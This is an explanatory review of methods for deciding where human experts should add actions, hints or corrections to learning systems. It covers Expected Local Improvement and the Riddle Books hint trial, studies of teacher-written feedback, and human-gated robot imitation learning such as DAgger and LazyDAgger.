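When none of a program's actions is good in some state, advice can't help until somebody writes a good action. Mandel and colleagues designed Expected Local Improvement, or ELI, for this situation. A learning algorithm chooses among the existing actions and learns from the rewards which ones work. People occasionally write new actions, and ELI picks the state for which they should write the next one.

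Designers of a customer-service program usually write a small set of replies and let the program learn which to use. Even the best policy for that set may perform far worse than one with a few more good replies to choose from. But designers who add replies can easily waste effort on states that hardly matter, as Mandel and colleagues warn. They may not notice, because a reply that no customer will ever see takes as long to write as any other.

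Mandel adds in his thesis that an expert often can't write a line of dialogue without knowing what came before it, so a request has to specify a state anyway. If new actions arrive too quickly, the program can't test them all properly, and if they arrive too slowly, it misses good ones. ELI selects the state for each new action but doesn't decide when to request one.

### Why bandit methods and uncertainty mislead

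Bandit algorithms are poorly suited to choosing where experts should add actions. If each state is an option and the quality of the expert's new action is the reward, the algorithm favors states where experts have already added good actions. For example, if a teacher writes a hint that gets 95% of students through a puzzle, the algorithm would tend to select that puzzle again, when the next hint should be for a different one.

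Most bandit algorithms also estimate the average payoff of each option, but averages are a poor guide to where experts should add new actions. Suppose the current hints for two puzzles each help 50% of students, and a teacher's new hints for either puzzle would help 40% on average. For one puzzle, every new hint would help between 35% and 45% of students, so none would replace the current hint. For the other, new hints would be spread evenly between 0% and 80%, so more than a third of them would be better than the current hint.

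*Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) covers bandit methods designed to find the largest single reward, a problem that Cicirello and Smith posed in 2005. These methods favour the option most likely to produce an extreme result, which would address the problem with averages. But they aim for one outstanding result, wherever it comes from, while a game needs a decent hint for every puzzle that matters.

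Clouse's rule asks for advice where the program is uncertain. That approach also fails here, because the program can resolve uncertainty about an existing hint by playing more, without any work from the teacher.

### From expected improvement to a score

Let V(s) be the value of state s if the program makes the best use of the actions it has, and V(s, x) the value after an expert adds action x. ELI starts from the average gain over all the actions the expert might write:

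expected local improvement = average of [V(s, x) − V(s)]

A bad new action leaves the value unchanged, because the best policy simply ignores it. Only improvements count, so the average gain can also be written as

expected local improvement = P(improvement) × average gain when there is one

Nobody knows the average gain in advance. ELI replaces it with the largest possible gain, Vmax(s) − V(s), where Vmax(s) is the value of the state if the best possible outcome always followed. In the hint game, that would mean every student solving the puzzle. Since an average can't exceed the maximum,

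expected local improvement ≤ P(improvement) × (Vmax(s) − V(s))

ELI estimates the probability of improvement from the number of actions the state already has. It starts by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is equivalent to starting with one success and one failure. If the state has n actions, none of them is better than the best of them, so ELI adds n failures. The result is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and n + 1, the standard way to describe an unknown probability given counts of successes and failures. Its mean is one success in n + 2 cases, or 1/(n + 2).

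ELI's estimate is close to the exact probability in a simple case. If the expert's actions are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the chance that the next action beats all n existing ones is 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 actions is equally likely to be the best. ELI's estimate is a third instead of a half when there is one existing action, and a sixth instead of a fifth when there are four.

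With V̂(s) as the program's estimate of V(s), the score is

ELI score = (Vmax(s) − V̂(s)) ÷ (n + 2)

The next table works through three invented puzzles with Vmax = 1.

| Puzzle | Actions so far (n) | V̂ | Vmax − V̂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One poor hint | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Four mediocre hints | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| One excellent hint | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.017 |

ELI selects the first puzzle for a new hint. If students try the hint and it is no better than the old one, the puzzle's score falls to 0.15. A second new hint that brings no improvement lowers the score to 0.12. After five such hints the score is 0.075, and ELI next selects the puzzle with four mediocre hints. If the first new hint had raised V̂ to 0.9, the score would have dropped to 0.025 and the teacher could have moved on immediately.

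In the simulations, a state's value also depends on how many steps remain in the episode, so ELI calculates a score for each possible number of remaining steps and sums the scores.

The upper bound makes the score easy to compute but discards information about how widely an expert's actions vary in quality. Mandel and colleagues criticize bandit methods for ignoring this variation, but the final ELI score doesn't measure it either. The two puzzles whose hints help 50% of students would both score 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.17, even though the teacher can improve only one of them. ELI can distinguish them only after the teacher has written several useless hints.

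### Optimism about new actions and old ones

Using Vmax overstates how much a new action is likely to help. Mandel and colleagues prefer this to an underestimate, which could lead the program to neglect a state with a lot of room for improvement. When an expert has written very few actions for a state, asking for another is the way to find out what is possible there.

V̂ is also deliberately optimistic, but its optimism lowers the score. If few students have seen an existing hint, ELI treats it as potentially good and waits before requesting another. The learning algorithm will keep trying the hint, so the estimate will become more accurate anyway. The first kind of optimism raises the score because the program needs more actions from the expert, whereas here it needs more experience with the actions it has.

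The standard version of ELI makes its estimate using the Best of Sampled Set (BOSS) method, which draws ten values that are plausible given the data so far and keeps the highest. Suppose one hint has helped 1 of 3 students and another has helped 100 of 300. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the highest of ten draws is typically about 0.72 for the first hint and 0.38 for the second. If each is the only hint for its puzzle, the ELI scores are about 0.09 and 0.21, so ELI requests a new hint for the puzzle with the well-tested bad hint. An untried hint would typically get an estimate of 0.93 and a score of 0.02.

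This also means that a new, untested hint pushes the estimate for its puzzle towards the maximum, so ELI requests hints for other puzzles until students have tried it.

### Improving the end of a path first

Mandel and colleagues reject the greedy rule of always adding the action that most improves overall performance immediately. Suppose a customer-service program solves 30% of problems. One customer in 100 mentions an error code without being asked, but the program's only reply to error codes never helps. A perfect reply would solve one more problem in 100, while a slightly clearer opening line would solve two more. An opening line that asks every customer for the code would solve no more problems, because the program can't yet use the answer. Under the greedy rule, experts would therefore keep making the opening line clearer, even though asking for the code and replying well to it could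 together solve nearly every problem.

ELI scores each state separately. Once enough customers have mentioned an error code to show that the existing reply is useless, that state has V̂ close to 0 and scores about 0.33. The opening has V̂ = 0.3 and scores 0.23, so the expert writes the reply to error codes first. When that reply works, the state's score drops, and the expert is next asked for an opening line. An opening question that asks for the code is now very valuable. ELI therefore tends to improve the states nearest the reward first, then the states that lead to them.

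The drawback is that the score leaves out how often people reach a state. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that a local measure may favour states that are almost impossible to reach, but reply that ELI's optimism about untested actions prevents this in practice. That reply is convincing for states that hardly anyone visits, but weaker for something like the out-of-the-way fractions puzzle that two students reach each week. After a year, about 100 students have seen its useless hint, V̂ has fallen to about 0.03, and the score is 0.32. An opening puzzle whose single hint helps 80% of students scores 0.07. ELI would therefore have the teacher write a hint for the remote puzzle, even though students would solve far fewer extra puzzles a week as a result. The score also leaves out how many minutes each action takes to write.

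### A guarantee against neglect

ELI could in principle ignore a state that still needs work. This could happen if experts add hints to later puzzles faster than students can try them. The untested hints push the optimistic estimates for those puzzles towards their maximum. The estimate for an earlier puzzle includes the rewards that come after it, so it rises too. This lowers the earlier puzzle's ELI score, even though nobody has improved that puzzle.

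Mandel and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, ELI does not neglect such a state forever. There must be some number of actions per state beyond which adding more raises the state's value by at most a small amount ε. The program's initial beliefs must give every outcome some probability, and the true environment must be a typical draw from those beliefs or from some class of environments that those beliefs allow. Each state must have two outcomes that lead to the same next state with different rewards, as when a student reaches the next puzzle either by solving this one or by skipping it. If experts then keep adding actions indefinitely, the available actions will eventually allow a policy within ε of the best possible.

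The proof is by contradiction. If ELI sends only a limited number of requests to one state, it must send an unlimited number to another, where n grows without limit and the score falls to zero. ELI can keep passing over the first state only if that state's score also falls to zero, which would require V̂ to reach Vmax. For that to happen, the estimated probability of the lower-reward outcome would have to fall to zero for one of the existing actions. The data prevent this because that outcome does sometimes happen in the true environment.

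Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is fairly weak, because any rule can obtain it by choosing a small share of states at random. It also has no time limit, so a teacher who has time to write 50 hints has no assurance that ELI will choose those 50 well. The case for the rule therefore rests on the simulations.

### Three simulated tests

Each state in the simulations started with one action. After every 20 episodes, or complete runs through the task, a program playing the expert added an action to one state. Unless stated otherwise, it picked the action at random from all those possible in that state. Mandel and colleagues compared ELI with choosing the state at random and with choosing it by how often it had been visited.

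| Test | States | Possible actions per state | Possible outcomes | Episodes | Actions added, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverswim | 6 | 2 | 5 | 500 | 25 |
| Marblemaze | 36 | 4 | 5 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Large Action Task | 13 | 2²⁰ (1,048,576) | 273 | 500 | 25 |

In Riverswim, a swimmer starts at one end of a chain of six states and must swim against the current to reach a large reward at the other end. The two possible actions are to swim left or right. Only one run in 64 starts with the upstream action available in all six states, and the swimmer can't reach the large reward if any state lacks it.

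In this test, choosing states by frequency did worse than choosing them at random, and ELI did better than both. Frequently visited states soon have no room for improvement, because even an expert who picks at random between the two actions has a 15 in 16 chance of supplying both within five draws.

In the Large Action Task, every state and every action is a string of 20 ones and zeros, and each state has one hidden best string. The reward is the number of matching digits minus 10, so a random action earns 0 on average and a perfect one earns 10. With about 25 additions over 13 states, a typical state ends up with three actions. The best of three random strings matches about 12 digits and earns about 2. Even a busy state with ten strings would have a best match of only 13 or 14 digits and still have room to improve, which is why the frequency rule could beat random choice here. ELI also did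 much better than random choice.

ELI's lead over random choice was especially large in Marblemaze, a grid of 36 squares with pits to avoid and a goal to reach. The program was given the locations of the goal and the pits, but not the walls, and the rule that a move leads to a neighbouring square or hits a wall. ELI could use this information to concentrate on squares that might lie on the best route. Mandel and colleagues then repeated the test without the information, so each move had 96 possible combinations of reward and next square. The lead shrank, but ELI still did well. This second result matters for dialogue and hint systems, because their designers seldom know so precisely what an action can lead to.

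Mandel and colleagues also tried simpler and more elaborate versions of the score. ELI-Limit assumes that every new action will be an improvement. To avoid endless requests for one state, it caps the number of actions per state and raises the cap once all visited states have reached it. It did worse than the version with 1/(n + 2) in both Riverswim and Marblemaze, so estimating the chance of improvement seems to help.

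The choice of optimistic estimate for existing actions also mattered a lot. BOSS did well in all three tests, but two alternatives, MBIE and UCRL, were less reliable. Both calculate how far an action's true outcome probabilities could plausibly be from those seen so far, then assume the most favourable case. In Riverswim, MBIE's formula lets the program shift half of the probability to the best outcome until it has seen an action about 13 times. In the Large Action Task, which has 273 outcomes, that takes about 385 observations, and the whole run has only 2,500 steps to share among 13 states. MBIE was slightly better than BOSS in Riverswim but poor in the Large Action Task, where it presumably went on treating almost every existing action as potentially excellent. UCRL's formula needs even more data. After 100 episodes of Riverswim, it still allows a shift of half the probability until an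 action has been seen roughly 180 times, and ELI with UCRL was the only version that failed to beat the simple baselines there. Anyone using ELI with a small number of students should therefore choose this estimate at least as carefully as the rest of the formula.

### Improving experts and poor ones

People may get better at writing actions with practice, which breaks ELI's assumption that the expert always draws from the same distribution. Mandel and colleagues simulated an expert for the Large Action Task whose new action had a one-half chance of beating the best so far and otherwise equaled it. ELI's estimate of that chance had fallen to a tenth by the time a state had eight actions. ELI still outperformed choosing states at random or by frequency, and ELI-Limit, which does not assume a fixed distribution, did no better than ELI. The mistaken estimate probably did little harm because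 it was similar for most states. The ranking therefore depended mainly on the gap between Vmax and V̂, and for this expert a larger gap meant a larger expected gain.

Another simulated expert was deliberately poor and more likely to suggest actions with lower rewards. Mandel and colleagues found that its additions worsened the performance of a program that picks its actions at random. A program that could learn which actions to avoid still did very well, particularly when ELI chose the states. It needed only an occasional good action, because it could try the bad ones a few times and drop them. The reported rewards include the low rewards from those trials.

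But this expert may not have been as poor as the description suggests. It chose each action with probability proportional to the number of digits the action got wrong. Taken literally, this means that its average action is wrong in 10.5 of 20 digits, compared with 10 for a random action. About 18% of its actions would get at least 12 digits right, against 25% of random ones. The experiment shows that ELI can cope with an expert who is slightly worse than chance, which is still interesting because people often assume that a helper must be reasonably competent.

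A poor human expert could be harder to cope with than the simulated one, which makes independent mistakes, so that every new request has another chance of producing a good action. A teacher who has misunderstood why students are stuck may write ten versions of the same wrong explanation. As n grows, ELI would eventually ask for hints elsewhere, but only after the teacher had wasted work on those ten.

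The experts in these tests were all programs that wrote actions instantly. Real teachers can read the existing hints, avoid repeating them, and reuse good ones elsewhere, so they might get more out of each request than the simulated experts did. They might also find some of ELI's requests puzzling or impossible to meet. Mandel's thesis later reports a live test in which experts wrote hints for a mathematics game.

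### Asking for a new observation instead

Sometimes a new action is the wrong thing to request. Suppose half the students stuck at a puzzle have misread the question and half don't understand subtraction. One hint helps 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and another does the reverse. If the program can't tell the groups apart, either hint helps 50% of students overall. If it can, it gives each student the right hint and helps 80%. A program using ELI would estimate V̂ = 0.5 for this state and ask the teacher for another hint, but a way to distinguish the students would be more useful.

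Keramati and Brunskill (2019), in *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, designed a program that asks for this kind of help. An observation is what the program can see of the current state, and several different states may look the same to it. For each observation, the program guesses how its past data might divide into two hidden situations with different rewards or consequences. It relabels the old data accordingly, works out the best policy for the divided version, and estimates from the same data how much that policy would earn. The score for splitting an observation is

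score = difference between the new and old policies × (value of new policy − value of old policy)

The program asks the designer for a new sensor or feature only if the highest score reaches a threshold. The score includes the difference between the policies, measured by KL divergence, because the estimated value can rise just because the estimates become more accurate. If the program would act the same way in both hidden situations, there is no point in telling them apart. A more careful version of the score, given in the appendix, also divides the gain in value by its uncertainty, since splitting an observation leaves less data for each half.

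Keramati and Brunskill tried the method on two small tasks. In Cheese Maze, two places that looked identical required different moves. The program found the split it needed and learned the best policy in fewer episodes than MC-AIXI-CTW, an earlier method that learns from the history of observations. In Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task that Torrey and Taylor also used, the program started with only two observations to cover a grid of 64 combinations of position and speed. It found the best policy within 100 episodes, using only three splits. However, the car always started from the same place at the same speed, which makes it easier to succeed with so few distinctions.

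As with ELI, the human was simulated. This designer accepted every proposal above the threshold and could always supply a feature that separated the two situations roughly as requested. A real designer would have to work out what the two groups of students have in common, then find a way to detect it. Keramati and Brunskill's example is a webcam with a program that recognises frustration, which could take weeks to add and which some schools would refuse. Their score, like ELI's, doesn't account for the effort required. A shared unit would let a system compare ten minutes of hint writing with a month of engineering, but the two methods calculate their scores differently.

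### When the actions come from elsewhere

Later work has mostly taken new actions as given and studied how a program should adapt to them. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) considers systems such as tutorial recommenders, where new items arrive from outside and the program does not choose where they are added. Its method learns which actions have similar effects, so it can make a reasonable guess about a new tutorial from its experience with similar ones. The programs in ELI's tests could not do this and had to learn about each new action by trying it.

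Chandak and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a program can lose when it has only some of the possible actions. If similar actions have similar effects, the loss shrinks as the gaps between the available actions close. Each further action then matters less, consistent with the falling chance of improvement in ELI. But the gaps close only if new actions come from all parts of the range, and a teacher who always writes the same kind of hint will leave some gaps open.

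Language models have reduced the early trial and error needed for a new action. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) gives a language model additional actions, such as switching to a calculator. At first the model is about as likely to choose a new action as it was to write the words that describe it, so it has a rough guide to when to use the action before any training with it.

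A language model can also propose the actions. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) uses one prompt to get several completely different and unexpected actions from a model, with instructions to avoid those it has already suggested. It uses another to have the model rate, from 0 to 1, how well each action fits a given hypothesis about the task. A model could do much of the routine writing for a hint game this way, and teachers could focus on the states where its suggestions keep failing.

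ELI in its current form would be bad at finding those states because its count n includes every action, whether a person or a model wrote it. After a model has written 18 useless hints for a puzzle, ELI's estimate of the chance that the next hint will be an improvement is 1 in 20, even if that hint would come from a teacher who has never seen the puzzle and might spot the problem immediately. The rule would need to count the failures of people and of models separately to direct human effort in such a mixed system.

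## The trial with teachers writing hints for a mathematics game

The simulated experts in the tests of Expected Local Improvement (ELI) supplied an action whenever the program requested one. To find out whether ELI also works with people, Mandel used it in Riddle Books, a mathematics game that students were playing online in the summer of 2017. His thesis describes the trial before it had finished.

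### Hints in Riddle Books

Riddle Books teaches students to interpret word problems. If John has 2 cats and 1 dog and the question is how many pets he has, the student makes one block for the cats and one for the dog, then draws a brace across both and labels it as the total. The student turns this diagram into an equation but does not have to calculate the sum.

A student who is stuck can press a button up to three times for increasingly specific hints. The game produces these from general rules, so they contain little about the story in the problem. *Crowdsourcing Accurate and Creative Word Problems and Hints* (Chen, Mandel and colleagues, 2016) explains that hints about the story work better but would take far too long to write. The game has hundreds of word problems, and even a simple addition problem has ten points where a student might need help.

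Chen and colleagues paid online crowd workers to write word problems and hints. When the workers wrote freely, only 44% of their word problems had the requested mathematical structure. This rose to 53% when workers also had to label the parts of their own problem. For the later trial, Mandel used education experts, whose hints could go straight to students. The experts cost more, so where they spent their time mattered more.

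The trial covered the first two sets of problems. To master addition, a student must complete two of the last three levels with no hints and fewer than two mistakes. The next set mixes addition and subtraction and requires one level of each with no hints and no mistakes. A level on which the student used a hint doesn't count towards mastery, so a hint helps a student reach mastery only if it teaches something useful for a later level.

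### The three arms

Two popular websites for educational games, Math Playground and ABCya, hosted the trial. The game assigned each student at random to one of three arms. The control arm kept the default hints. In the random arm, experts added hints for randomly chosen places, and in the targeted arm they added hints for places ELI chose. A reinforcement-learning algorithm chose among the available hints and updated its choices every night. All three arms started with data from the same 616 earlier students, who had seen only default hints.

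One expert had a master's degree in education and had taught high school for six years. The other had a doctorate in mathematics education and had taught high-school mathematics for two years. In each writing session they wrote ten hints, five for the random arm and five for the targeted arm, without knowing which were which. For each request, the screen showed the story, one or two diagrams that students had often built at that point, a correct diagram, and up to four existing hints so that the experts could avoid repeating them. In the final version of the trial, a new hint included a multiple-choice question that the student had to answer correctly before going on.

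The algorithm's reward for the addition set was

reward = 1 − 0.05 × levels played, if the student reaches mastery, or −1 if the student quits first

The second set added a reward of the same form for mastery and nothing for quitting. A student who masters addition in four levels and then leaves therefore scores 0.8.

### Groups and batches

A state in Riddle Books includes the level, the type of diagram on the screen, the number of times the student has asked for a hint there, and the student's progress towards mastery. A hint about a misplaced brace is as valid the second time a student asks for a hint as the first. Mandel therefore grouped all states with the same level and type of diagram, and made each new hint available throughout its group. With 14 levels and 39 types of diagram, there were at most 546 groups.

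ELI gives every state its own score, so he needed a way to combine the scores within a group. The three groups below are invented.

| Group | Scores of its states | Highest | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | Ten states with 0.05 each | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Choosing by the highest score favours A, even though a hint for B would be useful in two states. Choosing by the sum favours C, but the algorithm would then have to test the new hint in ten states that hardly need one, which is worse for the students who get it during those tests. Mandel used the average, which favours B. Its drawback is that a state few students reach counts as much as one that many reach.

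The other change was to request hints in batches, since people usually find it more efficient to write several in one sitting. Running ELI five times would typically return the same group each time, so the program took the five highest-scoring groups instead. The random arm also got five different groups. With batches, the experts write the fifth hint before anyone knows whether the first four work.

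### Six versions

The final design was the sixth. In version 1, ELI kept selecting the same group of states, presumably because a hint written for one state left the scores of its neighbours high. Mandel then changed the rule to account for groups.

Version 2 started well but increasingly selected places with very little traffic, and it never returned to a place it had selected before. ELI's optimistic estimate for untested hints, the best of ten draws, is supposed to keep it away from such places. But in Riddle Books, most possible outcomes, such as the student asking for another hint somewhere else, carry no reward. Even the best of ten draws was not very high, so ELI valued untested hints as if they were known to be poor.

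For version 3, Mandel gave more initial weight to outcomes that carry a reward, positive or negative. For example, if 10 of 100 possible outcomes carried a reward, his formula would raise their share of the initial weight from 10% to 77.5%. ELI now chose sensible places and returned to them when appropriate.

He warns that the same problem can return in larger games. If each draw has an even chance of being low, all ten will be low about once in 1,024 times, so at least one of 1,000 untested states will probably look hopeless by bad luck. ELI selects the state with the highest score, so it would tend to pick that one.

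In version 3, the new hints reached many more students in the targeted arm than in the random arm. The targeted arm earned slightly higher rewards than the random arm and about the same as the control. This was puzzling because hardly any students in the random arm had seen a new hint, so that arm should have matched the control. The only other difference Mandel knew of was that the game's files were larger in the two arms with added hints. He made the files smaller and equal in size for version 4.

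Version 4 also let the experts highlight parts of the screen. All three arms then performed about equally, and hints with highlights slightly lowered the immediate reward on average. Highlighting the right part of a problem may get a student through one level without teaching anything that helps on the next. Version 5 introduced the multiple-choice questions, which students had to read and think about. Rewards looked promising, but the hints were poor, especially in grammar. A bug also meant the system predicted that many students would go on to the second set when they would actually leave. Version 6 fixed the bug and brought in the two more experienced experts.

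ELI was choosing good places by version 3. The other three versions went mostly into getting hints that were worth putting there.

### Reaching students and helping them

Version 6 began on 21 June 2017. After three writing days about a week apart, the targeted and random arms each had 15 new hints. Mandel counted only students who had asked for at least one hint, since better hints couldn't affect anyone else. In the summer this left about 15 students per arm per weekday.

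Expert hints made up 34% of all hints shown in the targeted arm and 4% in the random arm. This is good evidence that ELI directed the experts to places where students ask for help. The low figure for the random arm isn't surprising, because 15 hints can cover less than 3% of the 546 possible groups.

A hint can be shown often without being useful, though. The algorithm starts with optimistic estimates of new hints, so it shows any new hint in a busy place often at first. Between the second and third batches, the share of expert hints in the targeted arm peaked and then fell, which suggests that many of them were no better than the defaults. Students could also get the same new hint repeatedly, which Mandel thought might frustrate them.

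The evidence that the hints helped students learn is much weaker. Total reward was negative in the control arm and 29% less negative in the targeted arm. Mandel notes that this difference could result from at least 15% more students mastering addition, but calls the results noisy and not fully conclusive.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows that 12 students could account for the difference. Suppose each arm had 225 students, which is 15 weekdays' worth, and everyone who mastered addition took four levels and then left. If 83 students mastered addition in the control arm and 95 in the targeted arm, the total rewards would be −75.6 and −54, a difference of 29%. Even if the hints made no difference, a gap of at least 12 students would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

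Another reason for caution is that the random arm came out ahead of the control, although its students saw almost nothing but default hints and should have done about as well as the control students. If chance can produce that gap, it may also account for part of the targeted arm's lead.

Mandel planned to continue the trial for at least another week, which would have added about 75 students per arm at the summer rate. The publication list on Mandel's website runs to 2023 and includes no later report of the trial.

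### If the experts had chosen

The experts did not choose the places themselves in any arm, so the trial compares ELI with chance, not with human judgement. Chance is easy to beat when most places get little traffic. The trial also had no arm that sent experts to the busiest places. That would have been a harder baseline to beat, because the game had so few expert hints that the busy places probably still had plenty of room for improvement.

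In an arm that tested human judgement, the experts would write the same number of hints but choose where to put them. They could browse the levels, see how often students had asked for help at each point, and look at the diagrams those students had built. Their browsing time would count as part of their effort. Ideally, one expert would choose the places and the other would write the hints, with the first expert's requests mixed in among those from ELI and from chance so that the writer couldn't favour any arm. If another group of experts chose places without seeing any student data, the trial could also show how much their knowledge of students is worth on its own.

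The experts in the Riddle Books trial might not have chosen well at first. Mandel describes them as largely "blind" because the system gave them very little feedback on how their earlier hints had performed, and several people asked him for more training. Such feedback might improve their choices quickly. In *Predicting the unpredictable*, Foster and Stannard (2026) describe a study in which seven secondary-school mathematics teachers predicted what percentage of students would choose each answer to a multiple-choice question, then saw the real figures. All seven became more accurate, with the sharpest gains over the first three sessions of 20 to 30 minutes. But seven teachers is a small sample, and someone who can predict a mistake may not know how to correct it.

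### Teachers predicting mistakes

The closest evidence on how well teachers choose comes from ASSISTments, an online platform for mathematics assignments. In *Identification, Exploration, and Remediation* (2023), Gurung, Baral and colleagues reported on teachers and instructional designers who tried to predict common wrong answers in two activities and wrote feedback for them. The table counts a wrong answer as common if at least five students gave it on their first attempt.

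| Activity | Wrong answers predicted | Predictions that proved common | Common wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 270 | 88 | 15 |
| Two-step equations | 359 | 228 | 192 |

Half of the 629 predictions were for answers that fewer than five students gave. In the equations activity, the teachers and designers also missed almost half of the common mistakes. They used templates that each covered many similar problems, so they wasted less writing than one might infer from these figures, but Gurung and colleagues still called the approach highly inefficient.

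The feedback didn't help on average either. In the equations activity, students who could get it were less likely to reach mastery. The coefficients in the paper's results table imply a drop from about 94% to 92% for students of an average teacher, though the text gives a larger effect. In the order-of-operations activity, the feedback had no significant effect on mastery. So the harm occurred in the activity where more of the predictions were right. The messages for equations were long and detailed, while those for order of operations were short. The two groups worked on similar but not identical problems, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result.

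### Letting data choose and teachers write

In a second study from the same year, *How Common are Common Wrong Answers?*, Gurung, Lee and colleagues used past data to find the mistakes. They examined five school years of ASSISTments records and found 1,045 problems with wrong answers that were common in at least two of those years, even though the students and teachers had changed. They then built a tool for teachers to write feedback on these answers. In a randomised test, students who received the feedback were more likely to get the next problem on the same skill right. The feedback had no significant effect on their performance on the next problem in the assignment, which could test a different skill.

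This looks better than the result when teachers made the predictions, but the form of the feedback and the measure of success also differed. Choosing the most common mistakes is also a frequency rule, so it should work well only until teachers have dealt with those mistakes.

Other systems leave more of the choice to the writer. In E-TRIALS's *Common Answer Feedback Study*, researchers see the ten most common answers to a problem, including the correct one, and decide which deserve feedback. *The Rise Framework* (Bodily, Nyland and Wiley, 2017) plots how much students use each piece of course material against their grades on the related tests. If students use a page heavily but still get poor grades, it is an obvious candidate for rewriting. Wiley later released software for this, to help course designers spend less time looking for weak material and more time improving it. Unlike ELI's score,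 the plot accounts for usage directly, but it can't show whether the page caused the poor grades.

Data on mistakes can also reveal problems that experts wouldn't think of. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2022) worked on a system for beginning programmers, who write examples of what a program should do before they write the program. The system tests these examples against deliberately flawed programs, which instructors design by anticipating misunderstandings. Because instructors can miss some misunderstandings, the researchers looked for them in the students' incorrect examples.

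None of these studies gives people and an algorithm the same budget and compares the places they choose. Writing hints now takes much less effort, however. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on ASSISTments in which explanations by GPT-3 worked better than no help and about as well as explanations by teachers. In a follow-up, checking the explanations with GPT-4 removed many of the faulty ones. Both models are long out of date, so newer ones should make fewer plain errors. But the review also reports weaknesses in how language models teach. In one study of logic proofs, the models' hints were 75% accurate but often failed to justify a step or guide students towards the best solution.

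In *PromptHive* (2024), subject experts write one set of instructions for a whole textbook, and a language model writes the individual hints. Participants told the model, for instance, to start with general hints and make them gradually more specific, or to hold back the answer until the last hint. An expert can change every hint in the book by editing a sentence. That edit may make some hints worse, so someone still has to decide which ones to read.

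## Robot corrections: whether the person or the robot decides when help is needed

A teacher can write a hint days before a student needs it, but a robot about to drop a plate needs help within seconds. Either a person has to be watching, or the robot has to call for help in time. Knowing how robots fail after learning from human demonstrations helps in comparing these two approaches.

### Why copied behaviour drifts

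In imitation learning, a person performs a task many times, often by steering the robot remotely, and a program learns to predict the person's action in each state. The demonstrations mostly cover states that a competent person reaches. For example, if a driver always stays in the middle of the lane, the data contain almost no examples of steering back from the edge. After one small mistake, the robot is in a state it has hardly any data on, so it is more likely to make another.

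*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly these errors can build up. Suppose a program picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the task takes T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the program would make Tε of them on average. In the worst case, the number grows in proportion to T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the program would average 0.1 mistakes per run in the first case, and about 5 if the first mistake ruins every step after it. Doubling the task's length doubles the first figure and nearly quadruples the second.

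Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's actions in the states that the robot itself reaches. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the program trains on the demonstrations. Then the robot tries the task, and the expert supplies the right action for every state it visits. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds, the expert can control the robot part of the time, to avoid labeling states that only a poor policy would visit. With enough rounds, mistakes grow only in proportion to the task's length, T, if a single wrong action does limited damage.

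DAgger collects labels in relevant states, but it needs a label for every state the robot visits. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would need 6,000 labels for ten minutes of movement. A program can easily supply that many, as in one of the tests by Ross and colleagues, where a planner supplied the labels for Super Mario Bros.

### Letting the driver take over

People also give worse answers under this arrangement, according to *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018). In DAgger's early rounds, a weighted coin toss at each step determines whether the car follows the driver or the program being trained. A driver whose steering works only some of the time perceives this as lag and may start to over-correct. If the car never follows the driver's commands, the driver gets no feedback. The program then learns from these distorted actions.

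HG-DAgger is human-gated. The learner drives until the person thinks it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and hands back control when ready. Only the person's actions during these stretches go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 recorded actions, and then had five more rounds of about 2,000 actions each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the learner gained control. On a real car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road in the first 5,000 samples. DAgger and plain imitation each had one collision, and DAgger left the road once while plain imitation left it six times. Kelly and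 colleagues acknowledge that this is too little driving to establish much.

The program also used the interventions to set a threshold for the learner's uncertainty. The learner was an ensemble of neural networks, and its uncertainty was how much their outputs differed. The program recorded the uncertainty at each takeover, and the threshold was the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the finished policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in a state above the threshold as when it started below it. A person who has watched a robot for a while can therefore help set the level of uncertainty at which it should later call for help.

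### The price of a switch

Robot-gated methods save people from constant watching, but every call interrupts whatever else they are doing. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, include this in the cost. If L is the time one switch of control takes, measured in robot steps, then

burden = L × number of switches + number of actions the person takes

Each intervention involves two switches between the robot and the person. If each switch takes L steps, ten interventions of two actions each take 20L + 20 steps, while two interventions of ten actions each take 4L + 20. Both provide 20 human actions, but when L is 30, the first takes 620 steps and the second takes 140.

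An earlier method, SafeDAgger, makes many short requests for help. It gives the person control when a classifier predicts that the robot's action would differ from the person's by more than a set limit, and returns control to the robot when the predicted difference falls below the same limit. If the predicted difference hovers around the limit, control can switch repeatedly.

LazyDAgger uses a different test to return control to the robot. While the person is in control, the program can measure the difference between their action and the one the robot would have taken, instead of predicting it. It returns control only when this difference is below a second, stricter limit. Using two limits avoids constant switching, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. LazyDAgger also adds small random disturbances to the person's actions so that the robot gets corrections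 from a wider range of states.

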